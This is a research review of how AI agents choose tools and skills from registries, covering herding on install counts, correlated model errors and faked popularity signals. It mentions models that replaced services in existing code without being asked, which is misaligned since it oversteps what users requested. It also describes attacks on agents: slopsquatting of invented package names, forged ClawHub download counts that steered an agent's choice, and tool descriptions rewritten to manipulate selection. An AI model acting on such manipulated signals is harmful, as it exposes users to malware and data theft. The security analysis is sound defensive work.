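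These theorems rule out certainty, which is a demanding standard. An agent with accurate beliefs skips the test only when the expected loss from skipping it is smaller than the test's cost. In the 5% example, it is wrong at most one time in twenty. The objection is much stronger against the naive agent in the table's last row, which would skip any test costing more than 2% of the gap even though the true chance that A is worse is 37%.

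The tester also bears the whole cost of a test, while others share the benefit. If a test costs half the gap, no agent will run it for itself, because it is worth only 37% of the gap to each agent. But if 1,000 later agents would follow the result, the test would be worth 368 times the gap to them combined. A company that runs 1,000 agents therefore has reason to test once for all of them, and so does a registry.

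Some defects don't show in a test. By scheduling trial meetings, an agent can find out that a calendar skill mishandles time zones, but it may not discover that the skill sends a copy of the calendar to a stranger or fails when the clocks change in March. If complaints reach the listing, a long history of use by other people may be better evidence of such faults than any test an agent can run in five minutes.

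When an agent's private test confirms A's lead, the result doesn't help anyone else, because the resulting install looks the same in the count as a copied one. Publishing test results would help, but the record has to be cumulative. The survey shows that wrong cascades can still last forever if each agent sees the earlier choices but only the previous agent's signal.

### Popularity as a filter against invented names

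Another practical argument for popularity concerns safety rather than quality. Language models sometimes name packages that don't exist. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five recent models about 40,000 programming questions each and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they named were invented. The five models had 104 invented names in common. An attacker can register such a name and wait for someone to install the package, which is called slopsquatting. Within about six months, someone had registered real packages under 25 of the 2,282 invented names, and at least one of those packages carried malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

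Checking that a package exists catches an invented name only until somebody registers it. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a detector for code written by small open models, and half of the 179 names it flagged were already on PyPI. Many were lookalikes of well-known projects, though a flag does not prove that a package is malicious. A newly planted package starts with no downloads, so requiring a minimum count should screen it out while it is new. There is also evidence besides download counts. Raj and Sahu's detector did not use them, and 82% of its signal came from the number of maintainers and the presence of a link to a GitHub repository.

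The filter also fails if an agent chooses a popular tool and then installs something else. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) gave models the names of GitHub projects and asked for their addresses. The models rarely got the owner wrong for famous old projects, but usually did for ones that had recently become popular. Assistants also often got the names of popular ClawHub skills wrong. A high count on the real listing does not protect users in such cases, and it may attract attackers, who want names that many people will ask for. In one set of trials, a coding assistant got the right project 93.4% of the time when it searched the web first, and almost never when it didn't. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) reports a similar weakness in coding agents, which install whatever a project's documentation names. A security instruction, combined with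 an automatic check of the name, source and version before installation, removed most of this weakness.

This argument supports requiring a low minimum number of installs rather than choosing the most popular skill. If an agent requires 100 installs, A's 1,020 and B's 980 both pass, and the agent can choose between them by reading and testing. Even a low minimum excludes every honest new skill until others take the risk of installing it. It also works only while faking 100 installs is harder than producing a malicious package.

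## The case that shared models, not copying, make agents agree

Agents that share a model may all install calendar skill A without copying one another. The install counts then reflect their agreement without causing it, so hiding the counts would do little to change what the agents install.

Agents that share a model can also be wrong about as often as agents that copy each other. Suppose all the agents run on one model and get the same signal, which is right with probability p = 0.6. They all install whichever skill it favours, so over many pairs of skills they settle on the worse one 40% of the time, compared with about 37% in the cascade model. Hiding the counts would help only in the cascade model. Its agents would then rely on their own independent signals, and the majority would almost always choose the better skill.

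### How many opinions a thousand agents have

Most groups of agents fall somewhere between full independence and one shared signal. The usual measure of the overlap is the correlation ρ between two agents' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the agents always err together. If n agents vote and each vote has variance v, the average vote has variance v × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. An average of m independent votes would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

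n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 agents and a correlation of 0.3, this is about 3.3. With ten agents it is already 2.7, and adding more can never raise it above 1/ρ, which is 3.33.

The formula describes how much an average varies, which isn't quite the same as how often a majority is right. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) derives the formula and shows that a majority's accuracy depends on how the votes are linked. If all 1,000 agents share one signal for 30% of tool pairs and have independent signals for the rest, the correlation is 0.3 and the majority is right about 88% of the time.

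Now suppose that each agent has a 55% chance, on every pair, of following one common signal. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) shows that agents who follow a leader with probability π have a correlation of π², provided the leader is as accurate as they are, so the correlation here is again 0.3. When the common signal is right, 82% of agents install the better tool, and when it is wrong, only 27% do. The majority therefore follows the common signal and is right 60% of the time, although the effective number of opinions is still 3.3. A model that misreads a few kinds of listing would resemble the 88% case, and a model with a slight bias that affects every choice would resemble the 60% case.

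In *Bridging Dependence*, the common signal comes from an opinion leader whom others follow. Copying also produces correlated choices, so finding them on a registry doesn't prove that agents share a model. Tests in which each model answers alone avoid this problem.

### When a better algorithm makes everyone worse off

In the best-known theory of monoculture, Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. The evaluators err independently, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get identical rankings. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

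The result depends on two conditions:

- *Preference for the first position.* If two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the next one on that list. A committee with two posts to fill should then hire its top choice, meet again the next day and rank the rest afresh, instead of hiring the second name on its original list.
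- *Preference for weaker competition.* The firm that hires second finds better people left over if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

Suppose a firm's rival uses the algorithm. If the algorithm is no more accurate than the firm's own evaluator, the firm prefers its evaluator, because an independent ranking helps when it hires second. If the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm prefers the algorithm. At some accuracy in between, the firm does equally well with either, so it would lose nothing by going back to its evaluator. If its rival then went back too, the firm would gain from the weaker competition, so both firms would be better off with their own evaluators. But if the algorithm is slightly more accurate than at that point, each firm does better by using it whatever the other does, so both use it and end up worse off than if neither did.

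The value of a fresh judgement carries over from hiring to calendar skills, but the advantage of weaker competition doesn't, because a candidate can take only one job, whereas A can serve every agent that installs it. Even in hiring, the harm may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that monoculture makes it more likely that the same people are shut out everywhere. It finds the informational objection more compelling, and that objection matters most for tools, because if every agent installs A, nobody learns how B would have done.

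### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. So did more accurate models, even from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

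Some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, and good models may choose those answers more often for that reason. This may explain some of the agreement. The agreement rates also can't go directly into the formula for effective opinions, which requires the correlation between errors.

Kohli (2026) measured the correlation between models' errors in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes nine models worth 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely above the best single model's 71.8%, whereas a simulation of nine independent judges with the same error rates reached about 94%.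 The presence of pairs that are hard for everyone explained only 7% of this shortfall, or up to 13.5% with a finer measure of difficulty. Across this and two similar datasets, the models provided 2.2 to 2.5 effective votes and the human annotators 4.0 to 5.8, so people's errors also overlap, but less.

Using models from different developers reduces shared errors somewhat. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 open models on true and false claims and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Errors correlated at 0.36 between two models from the same family and at 0.26 between two from different families.

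| Correlation between errors | Effective opinions from 10 agents | From 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 (different families, Gorbett and colleagues) | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 0.36 (same family, Gorbett and colleagues) | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 0.39 (nine-model panel, Kohli) | 2.2 | 2.6 |

By this measure, a registry whose thousand agents use models from many families gets about one more opinion than a registry whose agents all use models from one family. If all the agents used exactly the same model, the correlation would presumably be even higher.

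The overlap can be much worse in specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

Agreement can still be useful if the shared judgement is good. Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real résumés. Among markets where firms used language models, firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model and best when they used the latest models from several companies. Those models were more accurate than a random selection, though their errors were more similar. Likewise, if one shared model picked the better calendar skill 90% of the time, its users would be far better off than a herd of independent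 agents with p = 0.6, which settles on the better skill 63% of the time.

### Choosing tools with no counts in sight

Unlike an exam question, an agent's choice of tool from a registry often has no single right answer, because several tools would do the job. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied such choices using APIs, which are services that a program can call over the internet. The researchers took APIs from a commercial marketplace and formed ten groups of five that could do the same job, such as forecasting the weather. Seven models handled 100 requests for each group. The models saw the APIs' names, descriptions and parameters (the inputs a tool accepts), but no popularity figures. Because models tend to favour whatever comes first in a list, the researchers ran each request five times and rotated the list so that every API came first once.

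A model with no preference would have used each API 20% of the time. Bias, measured as the share of choices that would have to move to make the split even, averaged between 25% and 37%, depending on the model. A bias of 37% would mean, for example, that one API got 57% of the choices and the other four shared the rest equally. Five of the models, from five different developers, tended to favour the same APIs. GPT-3.5 and ToolLLaMA, two older models, agreed less with the others.

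The best predictor of a choice was how closely an API's description matched the request, but the measured features explained less than 40% of the variation. Popularity could account for some of the rest, since these are real services that may have appeared in a model's training data. It probably isn't the main cause, because scrambling the names changed the choices less than scrambling the descriptions did. In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) raised selection rates from about 20% to as high as 81% by rewriting only the tools' names and descriptions.

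*Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) tested which details affect these choices. Five models from different companies chose between tools for five tasks, such as sending an email or reporting a software issue, with 50 requests per task. In each comparison, the tools differed in only one respect: the server name, the tool name, the description or the parameters. The researchers varied the tools' order so that position would not distort the results.

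Changes to the parameters had the largest and most consistent effect. When one email tool's recipient field was named "to" and the other's was named "recipient_id", the models picked the "recipient_id" tool in only 1% to 10% of trials. They picked a tool with a field named "receiver" in 35% to 51%. The models probably avoided "recipient_id" because it sounds like an account number, and the requests contained email addresses. When both tools came with the same explanation of the field, the gap disappeared.

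The five models agreed without copying because they all made the same sensible guess from the same small clue. Calendar skill B could likewise lose most of its users because its author named a field "attendee_id". Differences in function still mattered more. When the user wanted to copy in another recipient and only one tool allowed it, all five models chose that tool every time.

When tools differed only in their names, models often chose by position. In one task with two tools, all five models took the first one listed in 92% to 100% of trials. This makes shared habits harder to distinguish from copying. If a registry sorts by installs, an agent that habitually takes the first result follows popularity without reading the install counts, and hiding the counts while keeping the order would not change its choice.

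These experiments give the model a short list of candidates, but a coding agent often works without one. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 2,430 open-ended prompts in four new software projects, using three Claude models. A typical prompt asked which database to use, and none named a tool. Among the 2,073 responses with a clear main choice, GitHub Actions got 94% of the picks for automated testing and deployment, and Stripe got 91% for payments. Within the same programming language, all three models chose the same tool most often in 18 of 20 categories.

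Existing popularity doesn't explain all of these choices. Redux, a long-established library for managing an application's state, was not the main pick in any of 88 responses, although the agent mentioned it 23 times across the study. In 252 responses, the agent wrote its own solution instead of using an existing product.

Ong and Vikati published the study through their company Amplifying, which tracks AI recommendations. *What does AI actually recommend?* offers the company's data to people "tracking your brand", so Amplifying has a commercial interest in convincing companies that such recommendations matter. Claude extracted the picks from its own responses, with about 85% accuracy in a sample of 50 that the researchers checked by hand. According to Ong and Vikati, the three models share the same base training data, so their agreement is weak evidence about agents from other developers.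 The study also can't show whether the models favor Stripe because it is better or because it appears more often in training data.

### How popularity gets into the model

The slow loop through training data offers one explanation for these shared preferences, because popular libraries fill the public code that models learn from.

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 525 Python tasks that did not name a library. The models used NumPy, a very popular library for numerical work, in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions did not use it. The prompts told the models to use some outside library, which could have inflated this figure, though other wordings gave similar results. Each model used 32 to 39 libraries in total, but the reference solutions used only 34, so this is weaker evidence of low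 diversity than the researchers suggest.

An experiment in *BiasBusters* shows that exposure during training can increase a model's preference for an API. The researchers gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, extra training on about 3.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) filled with one API's description. The API's share of choices in its group of five rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. Nearly all of the increase came in the first third of the training, and the share never reached the 20% expected from an even split.

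Whether the loop magnifies a lead depends on how often models suggest the more common option. Suppose 1,020 public projects use A and 980 use B. If the next model suggested each in proportion, A's share would stay at about 51%. If it suggested A 90% of the time and people published another 2,000 projects following its suggestions, A would have 2,820 projects and B 1,180, so the model after that would learn from data in which A's share was about 70%. Some evidence suggests that models do exaggerate in this way. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues, who found less variety in the code a model wrote than in the code it learned from.

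Popularity can also make a tool more useful to agents. According to *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025), models succeed more often when they write code with mainstream languages and frameworks. So a developer who prefers a niche framework on its merits may have good reason to choose the popular one, because the agent will make fewer mistakes with it. This resembles Arthur's competing technologies, where each adoption makes a technology more useful to later adopters.

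Some preferences have little to do with general popularity. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models favoured particular cloud providers and sometimes replaced services in existing code without being asked.

Evidence is mixed on whether the slow loop protects old leaders. Twist and colleagues found that models preferred established libraries to rivals whose GitHub stars were growing faster. Ong and Vikati tested newer models and found that the leader changed quickly. In their main JavaScript project, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the database library Prisma in 79% of its picks and the newer Drizzle in 21%, while Claude Opus 4.6 chose Drizzle every time. A new model can therefore overturn an old default, but in this project its picks were also unanimous. None of these studies tracks a library through the whole loop, from model suggestions to public code to the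 next model's suggestions.

### Telling a shared model from a herd

An experiment can separate copying from shared preference by changing only the counts. Agents on the same model choose between two skills with unfamiliar names, in shuffled order. Some see no counts, some see A ahead and some see B ahead. If 90 of 100 choose A when the counts are hidden and 92 do when A is ahead, copying explains very little. If the figure rises from 50 to 92, the counts caused the increase. When the experimenter swaps the counts so that B is ahead, agents that copy should move to B, and agents with a strong shared preference for A should stay with it.

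Another test is to run the same contest many times from scratch. In the cascade model at p = 0.6, about 63 of 100 separate registries would settle on B and 37 on A, because the outcome depends on which signals the first few agents happen to get. If all the agents shared one signal, all 100 registries would settle on the same skill. Real results would be less clear-cut, because a model doesn't always make the same choice when given the same prompt. When Ong and Vikati ran each prompt three times on the same model, it chose the same tool all three times for 73% of prompts.

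Copying and shared models can operate in one registry and strengthen each other. Suppose the first ten agents run on one model that misreads B's description, so all ten install A. The eleventh runs on a different model, and its own signal favours B. The ten installs provide only as much evidence as one signal, which cancels the eleventh agent's signal, so it should choose at random. If it treats them as ten independent signals, it puts the odds at 38 to 1 for A and installs A. The shared model creates the early lead, and the install count then spreads the error to agents that would not have made it themselves. A registry could reduce this by showing how many different kinds of agent contributed to a total. skills.sh already receives the agent's name with each install, though two differently named agents may run on the same model.

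Copying also makes agents more alike. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies the effective-number formula to teams whose members exchange answers, and treats conformity as a loss of effective team size. If agents on a registry copy each other's installs of A and publish code that uses it, developers may train the next model on that code. That model could then prefer A even when the counts are hidden.

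## The case that popularity counts are too easy to fake

So far, each of calendar skill A's 1,020 installs has represented someone who chose A, wisely or not. Security researchers worry about installs that never happened. They think an agent that relies on install counts is at greater risk from someone using faked installs to steer agents to the wrong skill than from a crowd that settled on that skill by accident.

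"Job Market Signaling", a 1973 paper by the economist Michael Spence, uses a model of hiring to explain when a signal deserves belief. Employers see an applicant's education but not their ability. An able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able one is worth 1. Education doesn't make either more productive, and each unit costs an able worker 0.5 and a less able one 1. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. An able worker gets the education, because it costs 0.75 and raises their pay by 1. A less able worker doesn't, because it would cost them 1.5 for the same raise. Education reveals ability here only because it costs less able workers more. If a unit cost everyone 0.5, everyone would get the education and employers would learn nothing from it.

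Popularity can pass this test when publishers have to earn their installs. A good calendar skill gathers installs at little cost to its publisher because users keep it and tell others, while the publisher of a bad one has to keep finding people who haven't heard that it's bad. But a merchant who sells installs charges both publishers the same price. The bad publisher may even be willing to pay more, since someone who steals passwords can earn more from an install than someone who gives away a calendar skill.

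### What a lead costs

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) reports merchants' prices of $0.10 to $2.00 per star, collected through Google in July 2024. Several sellers promised delivery within hours. Suppose skills A and B each have as many GitHub stars as installs, and a third skill, C, steals data and has no stars.

| What the buyer wants | Stars needed | At $0.10 each | At $2.00 each |
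|---|---|---|---|
| Put B ahead of A | 41 | $4.10 | $82 |
| Lift C to the 100 stars that find-skills looks for | 100 | $10 | $200 |
| Put C ahead of A | 1,021 | $102 | $2,042 |
| Match AutoGen, the agent-building kit with 57,500 stars | 57,500 | $5,750 | $115,000 |

(The cheapest merchant sold at least 100 stars at a time, so the first purchase would really cost $10 there.)

If first place brings C another 1,000 installs, the thief needs to earn only about ten cents from each to recover the $102. Spence's condition holds only if stealing data earns less than that per install.

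These prices are for stars, and ClawHub's install count should be harder to fake because each extra install has to come from a different logged-in user. But star merchants already control many accounts, and a publisher can get stars without a merchant, for instance by having agents ask their users for stars.

### Six million suspected fake stars

He and colleagues built a program called StarScout and ran it on public records of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024, which include 326 million stars. It looks for two patterns:

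- *Low activity.* An account stars one repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and never does anything else on GitHub.
- *Lockstep.* A group of at least 50 accounts stars the same group of at least ten repositories, and each repository gets at least 25 of those stars within 30 days.

The program flagged 6.0 million stars, 4.93 million of them through the lockstep pattern. Some repositories received these stars without buying them. Many very popular projects had a few, which the researchers think fake accounts hand out to look normal. So they kept only repositories that had more than 50 suspected stars in some month, where suspected stars made up over half of that month's stars and over 10% of the all-time total. That left 3.81 million stars, 18,617 repositories and about 301,000 accounts. The 3.81 million figure is the better estimate of how many stars people bought.

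StarScout found 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts in a malware campaign that another security firm had already exposed, so it misses some fakes. It is harder to measure how many honest stars it flags, because nobody can check whether a given star is sincere. As an indirect test, He et al. checked which repositories and accounts had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025. About 90% of the repositories StarScout had flagged for fake-star campaigns were gone, compared with 5% of a random sample. Among accounts, 57% of those flagged were gone, compared with 3.5% of a random sample. This suggests that the flagged repositories were mostly bad, although some may have been removed for pirated software rather than fake stars. The evidence about the accounts is weaker, since 43% of them were still there.

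Sudden popularity can also look like fraud. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026) examined GitHub stars on frameworks for building teams of agents. It flagged a star as suspicious if at least two of three conditions held: the account was new, its profile was empty, or the star arrived in an hour when the repository got 50 or more. On one framework, most of the flagged stars came from accounts created that same day. Purchased stars could produce this pattern, but so could a video that sends thousands of new users to GitHub.

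Fake stars made up only about 1% of all stars, but they were concentrated. In July 2024, the worst month, one in six of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars had a fake-star campaign. Most of the repositories with campaigns that have since disappeared had names advertising cracked software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, which an agent looking for a calendar skill would have little reason to open. Among the remaining repositories that the researchers classified, AI projects were the largest group apart from spam and phishing. Only 229 of the 18,617 repositories with campaigns had packages on registries such as npm or PyPI, and 70% of those packages had no other package depending on them. The six million fake stars show that forgery is cheap and common, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it works on people choosing software to build with.

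He and colleagues tested that separately by tracking repositories month by month. Doubling the fake stars a repository gained in one month was associated with about 5% more real stars the next month, while doubling its real stars was associated with 29% more. After two months, the association for fake stars turned negative. These are correlations, and may reflect careless maintainers who both buy stars and neglect their projects. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) reports a field experiment in which adding stars to GitHub packages did not increase downloads.

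This should discourage start-ups that want a lasting reputation. But malware campaigns need much less time, and 84% of the campaign repositories were active for under ten days. The trade in fake stars also continued after the StarScout data end. *Fake GitHub Stars and AI Videos Mask a Crypto Clipper* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a campaign that used fake stars and AI-narrated YouTube videos to spread a program that steals cryptocurrency.

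### Two forged counts on ClawHub

Early in 2026, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a skill named "What Would Elon Do" for OpenClaw, which was called Clawdbot and then Moltbot at the time. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, the skill promised to help people make decisions like Elon Musk, but showed users a harmless message saying they had been hacked. O'Reilly added about 4,000 false downloads. He told The Stack that developers in seven countries then downloaded the skill before he ended the experiment. The Stack doesn't give the number of real downloads, so the experiment shows that some people will download a skill with a forged count, but not how many the forgery persuaded.

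In March, the security company Silverfort did something similar on a larger scale. Its *Hijacking trust* describes a skill that managed Outlook email and scheduled meetings, but also sent the user's name and network domain to Silverfort. Silverfort gave the skill more than 20,000 false downloads, and within minutes it was first in its category. Over the next six days, Silverfort recorded about 3,900 executions in more than 50 cities, some of them at public companies. These count runs of the skill, so a single machine running it every hour would account for 144 of them. Silverfort published no second copy with an honest download count for comparison, and a useful-looking Outlook skill would presumably have found some users anyway.

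The researchers then asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks. It chose theirs, and its stated reason was that the skill had the highest score. This is the clearest reported case of an agent choosing a skill with a forged count, but it is one trial, and downloads were only part of the score. Under the formula that the blogger oolong-tea-2026 found in ClawHub's code that month, 20,000 downloads add 0.79 to a skill's score and 1,000 add 0.55. The forgery would have given the skill a 0.24-point lead from downloads over an honest rival with 1,000, which matters only if the two match the search about equally well. The agent might have chosen the same skill with an honest count, but no such run was available for comparison.

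Silverfort sells security products, and its report recommends its own plug-in for checking skills. O'Reilly founded a security firm, Dvuln. Both had reasons to make the danger look serious. But OpenClaw's developers repaired the flaw after Silverfort reported it, which supports the claim that outsiders could inflate the count. Only Silverfort's own account supports the figure of 3,900 executions.

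Neither experimenter had to buy anything from a merchant. While the flaws lasted, a fake download cost almost nothing, so people could not tell from a count of 20,000 whether a skill was popular or had never been used.

### A fabricated history and a recommendation from ChatGPT

Criminals have manipulated more than download counts. Island's *AgentBaiting* (July 2026) reported about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, more than 800 of which posed as skills or MCP servers. These appeared over 600 times in public AI registries and catalogues. Island, another company that sells security products, estimates that the whole operation had more than 14 million downloads, though this figure has the usual weaknesses of a download count.

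*Manufactured credibility meets AI-assisted discovery (Island)* (Neely, 2026) summarises a second Island report, from October, on a different campaign. The attackers had prepared 88 repositories that led to malware through packages on npm. The code did what it promised, but the attackers had faked the stars, the development history and the copies apparently made by other accounts. One of the repositories was an integration for the shopping platform Shopify. When Island's researchers asked ChatGPT for the best options in a new session without logging in, this repository was among the top recommendations. It also appeared in Google's AI Overview.

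Island could not say which signal led to the recommendation, or whether the attackers were trying to influence AI systems at all. ChatGPT may never have received the star count. It could have relied on a description that matched the question, or on a web search that ranked the page highly for other reasons. Showing that the forged popularity mattered would require asking the same question with the stars removed and everything else unchanged.

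### How a forged lead differs from a lucky one

An honest early lead can be wrong, but it still carries some information. In the cascade model, where each agent's own reading is right 60% of the time, the herd settles on the better tool in 63% of cases. A forged lead goes to whichever tool the forger owns. Suppose a fraction f of the leads an agent meets are forged, always for the worse tool. Following the leader is then right in

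(1 − f) × 63%

of cases. At f = 5%, this falls to 60%, no better than reading the descriptions. With more forgery than that, the agent should ignore the leader.

The possible loss is also greater. Someone who installs the worse of two honest calendar skills misses a few meetings, while someone who installs C may have a password stolen. Forgery also corrupts the count in exactly the cases where a quick test can't replace a long record of use, such as hidden theft.

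Feedback can make a forged lead permanent. When choosers respond to the square of the counts (r = 2), A needs more than 1.5 times B's installs to pull away, so its real lead of 1,020 to 980 would almost certainly not have lasted. Suppose A's publisher adds 1,000 false installs, which would cost $100 at the lowest price for stars. At 2,020 to 980, A is past the tipping point, and installs by real agents then extend its lead.

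Those real installs also make the fraud harder to detect. By the time A has gained another 8,000 installs, B will typically have about 2,300 in total, and the false installs will be just under 10% of A's count. If these were stars, A would now fall below the cut-off that He and colleagues used for a fake-star campaign. If the registry still finds and deletes all 1,000 false installs at this point, A leads by 9,020 to about 2,300 and keeps growing, whereas B would have overtaken A if the registry had deleted them on the first day.

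Popularity counts are also easiest to fake at launch, when a hundred false installs can outnumber all the real ones. This lets a dishonest publisher create an early lead that an honest one can only hope for.

### Whether platforms can keep up

One reply is that platforms repair these flaws, often quickly. OpenClaw's developers fixed the one Silverfort reported in under 24 hours. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, says ClawHub responded to reports of malicious skills in February 2026 by scanning published skills and blocking downloads of those it flagged. GitHub's own ranking also seems to resist crude forgery. Of the 18,617 repositories with fake-star campaigns, He and colleagues found only 78 on GitHub's Trending page, though the archive they used covered just five programming languages.

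However, repair has to come before real users arrive, and attackers can return. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* (2026) describes a malicious skill with 7,743 downloads, a count that may have been genuine. ClawHub removed the skill on 3 February, and a renamed version appeared later the same day. Between February and May, Unit 42 found five more malicious skills that the new scans had not blocked. After Unit 42 reported the skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. Removal does at least erase a forger's progress, because a new listing starts with a count of zero.

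Platforms can also discount suspect accounts, which raises the cost of the signal in Spence's terms. He and colleagues found that 57% of campaign accounts had been deleted. If the same share of bought stars disappeared with their accounts, each lasting star would cost $0.23 instead of $0.10. Putting C ahead of A would then cost about $237, which is still cheap for someone who steals cryptocurrency. Registries could go further by changing what they count or how much a count affects the ranking.

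Forged counts can also mislead people who check for malware. Seddik (2026), in *Skill Constellations*, traced how developers copied skills between GitHub repositories, and tested which repositories reviewers should check first. Reviewing the 100 repositories with the most stars would have prevented 0.5% of later adoptions of high-risk skills, compared with 14.9% for the 100 ranked highest by a model of copying. High-risk skills can do dangerous things, such as run programs, but are not necessarily malicious. Star counts barely predicted which repositories others copied from. Reviewers who go by stars will therefore look in the wrong places, but for the same reason, a forger who buys stars may not get many copies.

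Faking a popularity count helps a publisher only to the extent that agents, or the rankings they read, rely on that count. If agents choose mainly by description, C's publisher would do better to spend the $102 on rewriting C's description, a tactic that worked well in the *ToolTweak* experiments.

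## How much of today's popularity is produced by agents

A herd of agents can keep itself going only if agents make enough of the choices that feed the counts. In the earlier example, 70 of every 100 agents install whichever calendar skill is ranked first, so A keeps its lead over B, the better skill. Now suppose people use the same registry and ignore the counts, so that 60 of every 100 choose B. If agents make a fraction f of all choices, A's share of new installs is

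0.7f + 0.4(1 − f) = 0.4 + 0.3f

A keeps its lead only if it gets more than half of new installs, which requires agents to make more than a third of the choices. If agents make a fifth of them, A gets 46 of every 100 new installs, and B makes up its 40-install deficit after another 500 installs. Real people also look at install counts, so a smaller share of agents could be enough to keep A ahead, though people would then be causing part of the herding.

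An agent can run an install without choosing the package. When a user tells an agent to install A, the user has made the choice. An agent that sets up an existing project may download dozens of packages that someone else picked years ago. But if an assistant recommends A and the user types the command, the assistant influenced the choice more than the record suggests. Even a perfect count of the installs that agents run would therefore not show how many of the choices were theirs.

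### Package downloads

Other automated systems inflated package downloads long before agents did. Many projects use continuous integration, which rebuilds and tests their code automatically after every change, and each build may download the same packages again. On npm, each new version of a package typically gets 100 to 150 downloads from automated systems, according to *Download pumping* by the security company Tenable, which checked this by publishing its own test packages. At that rate, a calendar package with no users could reach A's 1,020 installs by releasing between seven and eleven versions.

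Some bursts are far larger. Amplifying's *npm downloads* reports that installs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rose from about 1 million a day to between 13 and 46 million a day for one week in May 2026, then fell straight back. Even at 13 million a day, that week's downloads equaled about three months at the normal rate. Amplifying uses the episode to show that installs can jump without an increase in new users.

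PyPI logs which program made each download, so researchers can remove known mirrors. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* did this and treated the remaining downloads as human. But agents install Python packages with pip and uv, as people do, so the "human" total still includes their downloads. According to *PyPI downloads statistics and continuous integration*, a discussion among Python developers, pip and uv seem to be the only installers that report whether a download came from an automated build. That information doesn't identify agents either, since an agent can work on someone's laptop or inside an automated build.

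Some installs don't reflect a preference for the package. *ADK Arena* set up a separate environment for each of 51 kits for building agents, then told a coding agent which kit to use. Downloads made for an experiment like this raise the counts of good and bad kits alike.

Pedraza Jiménez and Osborne, in *Data deep dive #1*, looked for the effect of agents indirectly, by tracking PyPI downloads of 40 popular data-science libraries for 16 months before and after Anthropic previewed Claude Code in February 2025. Average growth rose from about 2.4% a month to over 5.4%. Over 16 months, those rates compound to increases of 46% and about 132%. If agents caused the whole difference, they would account for about 37% of these downloads by June 2026.

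That figure could be wrong in either direction. Agents may have replaced installs that people would otherwise have made, in which case their share is higher, or companies may have run more automated builds, in which case it is lower. Pedraza Jiménez and Osborne also found that downloads of the libraries rose and fell with downloads of the kits that programmers use to connect software to AI models. After they removed the long-term trends, the average correlation for ten popular libraries rose from 0.22 to 0.33. But a project that uses both OpenAI's kit and the data-analysis library pandas raises both counts whenever it rebuilds, even if people chose both. The two researchers stress that the correlation doesn't establish a cause.

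### What 14 million downloads of agent tools show

MCP servers are built to give agents tools, so their downloads look like a more direct measure of agent activity. AISI found that the number of public MCP tools rose from about 5,000 to 177,000 in roughly a year, while downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million. These download figures appear to be monthly, because downloads totaled 78 million between November 2024 and February 2026.

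These numbers show rapidly growing demand for agent tools, but not whether people or agents are choosing them. A typical download occurs when a server is added to a coding agent on a new virtual machine. Either a developer or the agent may have run the command to add it, and the count rises by one in both cases.

The download count is also a poor measure of use. A server installed once adds the same amount to the count whether an agent calls it a thousand times or never. AISI could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download data, and the data exclude cached copies, private mirrors and servers that run remotely. The count also misses agents' use of tools built into apps. In December 2024, a developer published an unofficial Google Calendar server on GitHub. Anthropic and OpenAI added calendar tools to their own apps in April and August 2025, respectively. Someone who uses one of those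 tools has an agent managing their calendar but adds nothing to the unofficial server's downloads.

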